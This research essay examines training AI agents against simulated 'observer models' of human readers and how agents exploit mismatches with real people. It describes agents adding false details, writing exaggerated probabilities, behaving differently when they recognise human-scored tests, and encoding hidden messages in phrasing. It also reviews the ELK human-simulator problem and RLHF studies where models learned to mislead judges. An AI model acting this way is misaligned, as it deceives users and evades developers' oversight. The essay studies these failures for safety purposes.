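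Antibiotics don't cure colds, but a patient might think there is an 80% chance that they do. The agent writes, "Are you sure? Many people get this wrong." A simulated patient may take the hint and drop to 5%, since the underlying language model already has the correct answer. A real patient might drop only to 70%. The Brier losses are 0.0025 and 0.49 respectively. A full explanation of viruses and bacteria could improve the training score by at most 0.0025, so training hardly favours it over the hint, although a real patient needs the explanation.

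An agent can also exploit this gap through tone. For example, the agent trained against an observer that judged only phrasing answered "Pearl Harbor. Duh." People notice tone too, but they may not respond to it as the observer model does.

### Questions that nobody scores

An agent can mislead people on questions that aren't scored, even when the observer model matches people on every question that is. Suppose the question set asks only when a parcel will arrive. Customers distrust stated probabilities, and the observer model correctly includes this. If the assistant says only "70%", customers end up at 60%. The assistant finds that it can bring them to an accurate 70% by falsely adding that the driver has just set off.

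The false detail makes a correct conclusion more convincing, so it raises the score. A customer who goes home early to meet the driver is worse off because of the false detail, but the question set doesn't cover her belief about the driver. The mismatch formula gives zero here because both of its terms average over the same questions. To detect the problem, a developer would have to score people on the questions they actually use the message to answer.

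### Reading once and reading in real life

An observer model usually answers right after reading a message, but a person may skim it, act on it weeks later and tell someone else about it in the meantime. If the customer hears "70%" and tells her flatmate "It's coming on Friday", he may put the chance at 95%. His excess loss is then 0.0625, even though the assistant was accurate and the customer understood it.

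"Don't count on Friday" is less precise than "70%" but might be retold more accurately. The observer model accounts only for the loss of precision, so training favours "70%". Retelling can also help, since a flatmate who had a parcel from the same shop last month might correct a misleading estimate. A model that reads the message once and alone leaves out both effects.

### Drifting into the gap and planning for it

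An agent can come to write "90%" in two ways. Training may reinforce the habit because it scores well. Such an agent needs no representation of real customers, and it may simply use "90%" to mean a 70% chance. Or an agent may predict what the observer model and a real customer will each conclude, then use the difference to choose its words.

Both agents make the customer 0.04 worse off, but only the one that plans knowingly leaves her with a false belief. A drifting agent mostly repeats what worked in training, so its habits show up in a test with real people. An agent that plans can also exploit a mismatch it has never encountered before. If it recognises a test in which people supply the scores, it can write "70%" to the participants and go back to "90%" once the observer model is supplying the scores again, so the developer would measure no harmful mismatch.

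An agent can plan to exploit the gap only if it can predict its readers well and has a reason to care about the score, or some other aim that the mismatch serves. It can also drift into exploiting the gap without planning to, as long as the observer model is flawed and there is enough training.

### Saying what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an early worked analysis of an agent that represents both the facts and its observer's beliefs. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. If someone replaces the diamond with a good fake, the footage looks the same. But the system may have had to represent the swap to predict the footage, in which case it has information that the people watching lack.

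To extract this information, the developer adds a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only in cases they understand, so the developer trains the reporter on those cases and hopes its answers will also be honest in harder ones.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts the system's own information into words people understand. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that belief. Their answers match whenever people are right, and the human simulator scores higher where people make mistakes in the training data. If someone fools the camera, the two answers differ, and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

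The human simulator contains an observer model, but uses it to repeat people's beliefs back to them instead of correcting them. A conclusion score doesn't reward this unless the people watching also supply the answers counted as correct, in which case agreeing with them is the best strategy.

Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would favour the direct translator, then try to describe a case in which each method fails. The main attempts include:

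| Strategy | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person secretly tampers with the vault and supplies the correct answers | A reporter that copies an ordinary onlooker gets these cases wrong | The reporter copies an exceptionally thorough onlooker, who is still fooled by methods no person understands |
| AI assistants improve people's understanding | People can supply answers in more cases | Training may give the system knowledge that people couldn't acquire at a similar cost |
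| Penalise complicated reporters | Simulating a person means representing everything she believes | Translating may be even more complicated if the system's picture of the world is very large |
| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse work the system has already done | Working out what a person would believe may be quick enough |
| Compare answers across related cases | A reporter that admits tampering only when people can see it gives inconsistent answers | The reporter learns to look consistent by any check people can apply |

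They reject a method as soon as they find one conceivable case in which it fails. The last column therefore shows only that nobody can rely on these methods in every case, not that the methods would fail in practice. They describe their argument against consistency checks as far from watertight.

### A code between two machines

Early the following year, their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better methods and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe one family of proposals that closely resembles scoring by an observer's conclusions. The developer trains a second AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as predicting what will happen next in the vault, and rewards the reporter if the answers help. A human simulator leaves out the swap, so its answers should be less useful.

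The Alignment Research Center considers this most plausible when the second AI has limited computing power. Otherwise, a reporter could scramble its information so thoroughly that only a very powerful reader could recover it, and still get the reward. An honesty score based on what an ideal observer would conclude has the same problem when the agent encrypts its message.

But an observer model with limited resources can still share a code with the agent. By varying its phrasing without changing the meaning, the agent can pass on a great deal of information that people don't notice. Suppose a key is in one of 100 lockers, and the agent can write "The key is in one of the lockers" with seven independent choices between two wordings or punctuation marks. That gives it 128 versions of the sentence, enough to assign a different one to each locker. An observer model that has learned the code can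 identify the right locker from the wording, so its log loss is zero. A person still has to consider all 100 lockers and has a loss of 6.6 bits, so the mismatch is 6.6 bits.

A developer could rewrite every message in standard wording, or allow only "yes" and "no". The reporter could still send a code through its answers to questions that people can't check. Requiring consistent answers makes this harder, but the reporter might still choose one complete, consistent story from the many that fit what people can see, and use that choice as the signal. This may be impossible to do efficiently, and the Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that failed only under the more pessimistic assumption that it is possible.

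An agent can't develop a new code with an observer model that is fixed, though it may discover odd associations that the model already has. If the model keeps learning alongside a cooperative agent, the two can develop a code. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier kept learning, but their sneaky provers would have copied any signal that a solution was correct, making the signal worthless to the next verifier.

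### Training that made people easier to mislead

The best-known experiment with human judges is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Because collecting human ratings throughout training is expensive, developers usually train the model to score well on an automatic substitute. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether people approve of it, and whether the substitute rewards it.

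One of Wen and colleagues' tasks used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). A language model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Then 35 experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues tried two substitutes for human ratings on this task. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other was based on general preferences between chatbot answers.

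The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests. A pilot study showed that they mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the substitute rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Its verdicts correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as one student's did with another's (0.63) and more closely than the students' did with the program's actual correctness (0.49).

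The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that people judged correct.

| Task and substitute | Change in approval | False positive rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the first substitute and by 18.3 on APPS, while the answers' accuracy barely improved. The judges' effort hadn't dropped, since they used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs on APPS.

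After training, the QuALITY model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when defending wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, a program from the trained model passed all of the student's tests but 26.8% of the full set. A program from the original model passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

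Wen and colleagues call these effects unintended, meaning that the developers didn't set out to produce a misleading model. That doesn't show whether the model drifted into misleading people or planned to. They also tried a probe, a small classifier meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on cue, but it did little better than chance on theirs. This is consistent with drift, although a probe can also fail because it measures the wrong thing.

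*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, questions how natural the training was. They found that the code cut each QuALITY story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The substitutes were never given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model therefore had much more incentive to be persuasive than to try to be correct.

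Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general-preference substitute, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and complete stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they truncated the stories again and kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

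Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the APPS experiment, in which the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short. But they say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say that cutting inputs is common in widely used training software, and that they withheld the story from the substitute on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

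The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model's answers after the model has trained against a flawed stand-in for them. The QuALITY figures are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training because of the cut stories. The APPS figures seem more reliable, but only ten students took part.

### What carries over from approval to accuracy

A conclusion score rewards an agent when the observer's conclusion is accurate, unlike the approval reward that Wen and colleagues used. If an answer is wrong and the observer is 90% sure it is right, an approval reward might be 0.9 out of 1, but the Brier loss is 0.81, close to the worst possible. An agent trained on the conclusion score would therefore have no direct reason to defend wrong answers. In support of this, Wen and colleagues found that models trained for correctness misled people far less often when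 the models were wrong.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, show that rewarding approval can increase misrepresentation even when the simulated audience predicts people well. They trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. In one sales experiment, simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches to the original model's 55.9% of the time, and real people did so in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The two audiences nearly matched on this measure, but the share of pitches that misrepresented the product still rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

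That increase is small, and a language model did the checking. Misleading or otherwise harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. In the tenth, one model made fewer false claims on social media. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern after RLHF, when more answers got the top rating and more contained empty rhetoric, unverified claims or statements that were true but misleading. A more realistic observer would not fix these problems, because the reward did not depend on whether the observer was right.

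A weakness in the substitute can still affect people who took no part in the training. The APPS model was trained against two fixed tests, and its programs also passed tests the students made up later. An agent trained on a conclusion score would exploit a different weakness, since it gains when the observer model gets the answer right and people don't, but that weakness could also affect people outside the training.

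The difference between approval and accuracy also depends on where the correct answers come from. Trivia and grade-school maths have answer keys, but for a summary of a long report or a review of complicated code, the developer may have to ask people who have only a few minutes to judge it. If a wrong answer convinces them, the developer records it as correct, and an agent trained on the conclusion score gets full marks for convincing the observer model of it too.

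## Checking the observer model against people

A developer has to ask people what they conclude to find out whether an observer model misreads them, and the result depends on which messages they read. On the shop assistant's original messages, the observer model that moved every estimate halfway to 50% would have looked slightly pessimistic, which seems a safe kind of error. The harmful mismatch appeared only with the message "90%", which the assistant learned to write during training. That message raised customers' expected loss by 0.04.

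The check against people has to use messages that the agent produces after training against the observer model. It also has to compare the model's conclusions with people's on each message, because training can exploit the model's errors on particular messages even if the model is right on average.

### A test with real readers

The developer can test the observer model with messages that the agent wrote about the same situations before and after training. Each participant reads one version, chosen at random, and states a probability, such as the chance that a parcel will arrive by Friday. The developer then gives the observer model the same messages and compares its conclusions and losses with the participants'.

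Participants should be new to the agent, because people who have read hundreds of its messages know its habits better than a first-time customer does. They also shouldn't be people whose answers shaped the observer model, because those people can't show how well it predicts anyone else. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends improving a simulator with one set of human data and evaluating it with another. A developer who tries ten observer models and keeps the one that best matches a group of readers also needs to test it on a second group, because some of its advantage over the others is due to chance.

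Asking for a probability both before and after reading shows whether the message helped. But participants who answer the first question then know what to look for, so it is safer to get the starting probabilities from a separate group that doesn't see the message. Paying participants according to their Brier scores gives them a reason to report what they think, but it also gives them more reason to read carefully than a customer has. Time limits should match how long real customers spend reading. If customers spend ten seconds on a delivery update, a participant who studies it for five minutes will find a line about customs that the customers miss.

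Some questions should be ones that training never scored, such as whether the driver has set off. An open question about what else the reader concluded can reveal errors that nobody thought to ask about. The messages should come from the agent's ordinary output where possible, since an agent that recognises a test may write differently.

A small sample is enough to detect a large mismatch in conclusions. If customers' readings of "90%" have a standard deviation of 20 points, about ten customers can show that the average reading isn't the 70% the model predicts. Showing that the message makes people less accurate takes more data, because luck affects whether each parcel arrives. Even if every customer took the numbers literally, the developer would need the outcomes of about 165 parcels to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.04 increase in loss.

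Developers can't replace this test by judging whether the simulated answers seem realistic, because developers are likely to assume people are more rational than they are, as Liu and colleagues found language models do.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle. Thirty-one language models played the same roles, and the same agent served every customer.

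Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four compare how users behave, one compares how often the agent succeeds, and one compares users' ratings of the agent afterwards. Three separate groups of people did every task, so they could also measure how closely people match other people. People scored 92.7 on this comparison, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Anyone checking an observer model needs a similar reference point, because readers disagree with one another and even a perfect model couldn't match them all.

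The simulated customers were generally easier to serve than people. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

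More capable models were not reliably better at this. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, scored 74.7, and the more capable GPT-5 scored 72.4. More capable models did score higher within OpenAI's GPT series, but not consistently in other families. These models are well behind today's best, so the scores may be out of date.

The detailed results are more mixed than the abstract's description of simulated users' feedback as "uniformly more positive" than people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did and was more willing to use it again, but it was slightly less likely to think the agent had completed the task.

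That last rating is the closest the study comes to measuring a conclusion, because whether an airline has changed a booking is a matter of fact. τ-bench also checks the final state of the database, and people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that this check counted as failures. The check is too unreliable for this figure to show how often people were wrong, or that the agent misled its customers. It rejects some valid ways of completing a task, and other researchers have found errors in the tasks themselves.

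The behavioural scores also compare whole populations of users, so a simulator can send the right share of short or polite messages without drawing the conclusion a person would draw from any particular reply. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust simulated users in general, but developers can't use it to estimate how large the error would be for an observer who reads a message and states a probability.

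### When the simulator shapes the agent

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model as assistants, changing only the simulated user each copy talked to. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model trained further on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Other language models scored each conversation, and those scores were the training reward.

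They then asked 283 people to write something, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with two assistants side by side. Participants chose the reply they preferred at each turn, for at least five turns. The table compares these choices with the scores from simulated conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with simulator trained on human messages | How often people preferred it to the original |
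|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained against role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained against simulator trained on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing simulator. But people could hardly tell the first from the original, and they preferred the second to the first 57.3% of the time. A developer who tested the first assistant only against its training partner would have seen a 20-point gain that gave users almost no benefit.

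Switching to the other simulator reveals the difference between the trained assistants, but the first still scores 12 points higher than the original. The same language models scored all these conversations and supplied the training reward, so some of the gain may come from the assistant learning to produce what those models score highly. The writing tasks also differed from the simulated conversations. Still, a second simulator is more useful for finding a weakness than for confirming an improvement.

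A larger simulator trained on human messages produced significantly better assistants on a benchmark that Suh and colleagues used in place of human participants, but a larger role-playing model did not. This suggests that evidence about people matters more for an observer model than general ability does.

That evidence may not apply to other settings, though. UserLM-8B, one of the simulators in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, learned from real users' chatbot messages in much the same way. It scored only 62.0 on the customer-service tasks, and the other three specialised simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Zhou and colleagues attribute these poor results to the models' difficulty following complex instructions. An observer model fitted to chatbot conversations might likewise fail on medical notices.

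Suh and colleagues measured which text people preferred, not what they believed after reading it. Their simulators supplied only the user's side of the conversation, whereas the observer model in a conclusion score supplies the reward, so its errors would affect training more directly.

### Keeping the mismatch small

Limiting how far training moves the agent from its starting point keeps its messages close to the ones a developer has already checked. In the earlier example, a useless phrase went from 1 in 1,000 messages to about 75% of them when the drift penalty β was 0.25. It would reach about 5% with β at 0.5 and stay below 1% with β at 1. But the penalty would also limit useful changes. If a clear explanation were equally rare at first and really improved readers' conclusions by the same 2 points, the agent would use it no more often than the useless phrase.

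Refreshing the observer model with new human data doesn't have this drawback. After a round of training, the developer collects the conclusions people draw from the assistant's latest messages, refits the observer model to them and continues training. When people read "90%" and conclude 90%, the refitted model predicts that conclusion, and the assistant goes back to writing "70%".

Collecting new data after training also helps, because it lets a developer see the errors that training has made common. If a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 messages from the original agent, a sample of 300 messages has a 74% chance of not containing it. Once training has made the phrase appear in 75% of messages, about 225 of 300 contain it. The drawback is that each round requires a new group of readers.

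Kirchner and colleagues updated their verifier in each round, but used an answer key rather than people's conclusions. Suh and colleagues suggested repeatedly retraining user simulators but didn't test the idea. Telling a simulator how people behave may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

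Training against several observer models can help if at least one interprets messages as people do. Suppose the developer keeps the observer that halves each probability's distance from 50%, adds one that takes probabilities at face value, and averages their losses. For a parcel with a 70% chance, the assistant's best message is now "74%". Customers' excess loss falls from 0.04 to 0.0016, even though the developer never found out which observer matched them.

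Adding a third observer that also halves estimates would lead the assistant to exaggerate again. Language models are likely to share mistakes like this, and Zhou and colleagues found similar gaps across the 31 models they tested. They think agreement between simulators can show that a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but can't replace a check with people.

### An observer that notices something is wrong

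An observer may notice that an agent isn't behaving as expected without knowing what the agent is doing. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) built a defence on this idea in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. They call it ℵ-IPOMDP, after the IPOMDP, a standard model of agents that reason about one another under uncertainty. In that model, an agent can only represent others who reason less deeply than it does, so a deeper reasoner can exploit it.

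The defence was tested in an ultimatum game with simulated players. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks the sender either makes offers at random or is one of two self-interested types. Refusing low offers makes sense against a self-interested sender, who may then offer more, but is pointless against a random one.

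A sender who reasons more deeply exploits this by opening with a generous offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then offers very little, and the receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one.

The defence adds two checks. For each type of sender it can imagine, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers. It then checks whether the real sequence is about as repetitive as the simulated ones, measured by how much a file-compression program shrinks them, and whether the receiver's total earnings are within the range it would expect from that type. The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. When no types are left, it refuses every further offer, although this costs it money too.

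The sender can predict this response, so although it still pretends to be random, it has to vary its offers and give more away. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. However, strict settings led the receiver to reject senders who really were random, and some settings cut the receiver's earnings against a deceptive sender by more than half.

Neither game had human players. In the second, one player's gain was the other's loss, and only one player knew which of two payoff tables applied. An opponent who reasoned more deeply saw through that player's bluff and gained 2 points a round. With the defence, the bluffer noticed moves that a simpler opponent wouldn't make and switched to the option with the best worst-case result, and after that both players earned nothing.

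A parcel customer could use a similar check. Suppose an assistant says that each of 20 parcels has a 90% chance of arriving on time. She takes the figure literally and stops trusting the assistant if 15 or fewer arrive on time. If the real chance is 70%, she has a 76% chance of noticing. If the real chance is 90%, she has a 4% chance of rejecting the assistant by mistake. If the real chance is 80%, she has only a 37% chance of noticing, so an assistant that knows her rule can exaggerate less and usually go undetected.

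The halving observer model would detect no discrepancy, because it interprets "90%" as 70% and 70% of those parcels arrive. This kind of check catches an agent that departs from the observer model's expectations, but it can't reveal that those expectations differ from people's.

### Perfect feedback without a guarantee

Even an observer model that matched people throughout training might not be enough. The central theorem of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) concerns an agent that answers questions whose answers its developers can't observe directly. It builds on work by Christiano and colleagues, who described a reporter that says what a person would believe.

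Friedl and colleagues represent the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows what the agent sees, what determines its reward, and how facts in the world affect one another. An answer is honest if the agent considers it the most probable one. An evaluator, which could be a person or a program, makes its own best guess, and the agent is rewarded for giving the same answer.

Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an agent learns to predict whether each piece is correct. All the code used in training is simple enough for the engineer to label perfectly. One possible agent reports whether it thinks the code works, while another predicts the engineer's label. They give the same answers until they meet a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

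Let D be the agent's answer, E the evaluator's verdict and y* the most probable answer given what the agent can see. The two agents pursue different goals:

$$U_{\text{truth}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D=y^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad U_{\text{match}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D=E\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The proof has four steps:

1. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals there.
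2. The evaluator does make mistakes in some situation outside training, where the two goals require different answers.
3. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere performs perfectly in training but is dishonest in that situation.
4. The training method may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, so it may produce this one.

A companion theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest, under some technical conditions.

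The main theorem assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, and that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes. The assumption in the fourth step matters most. Friedl and colleagues say their result shows that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But the formal theorem applies only to training that is "indifferent" between agents that perform equally well, meaning that it could produce any of them as far as the developers know. Real training methods may favour some of these agents, for example because they are simpler. If developers could show that a method always favoured the honest one, the theorem wouldn't apply.

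The theorem is also about agents that assert a single answer, while a conclusion score concerns probabilities. But the proof relies on a more general lemma about any two goals that favour the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour elsewhere. One goal could be to give people accurate conclusions, and the other to give the observer model accurate conclusions. If the same messages are best for both goals throughout training, the lemma implies that training may produce an agent that pursues the second. That agent could mislead people where they and the observer model read the same message differently, such as in messages about a new product or in a new language.

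A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this. As Friedl and colleagues point out, such a rule rewards honesty when someone applies the score, but the agent also has to be honest after training, when there may be nobody scoring it. A drift penalty based on the agent's training messages doesn't help either, because both agents send the same messages during training.

If people supply the answers that count as correct, they are evaluators too, and the original theorem applies more directly.

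The theorem doesn't establish how likely any of this is. It rules out certainty for one kind of training, so a method that produced an honest agent 99% of the time would be consistent with it. It also doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings, which might distinguish two agents that behave alike. A parcel service could test most of the situations its assistant will meet, leaving few where the two goals could differ. The developer of a general assistant would have to keep testing samples of its messages with people after release, and some users might be misled before a test revealed the problem.
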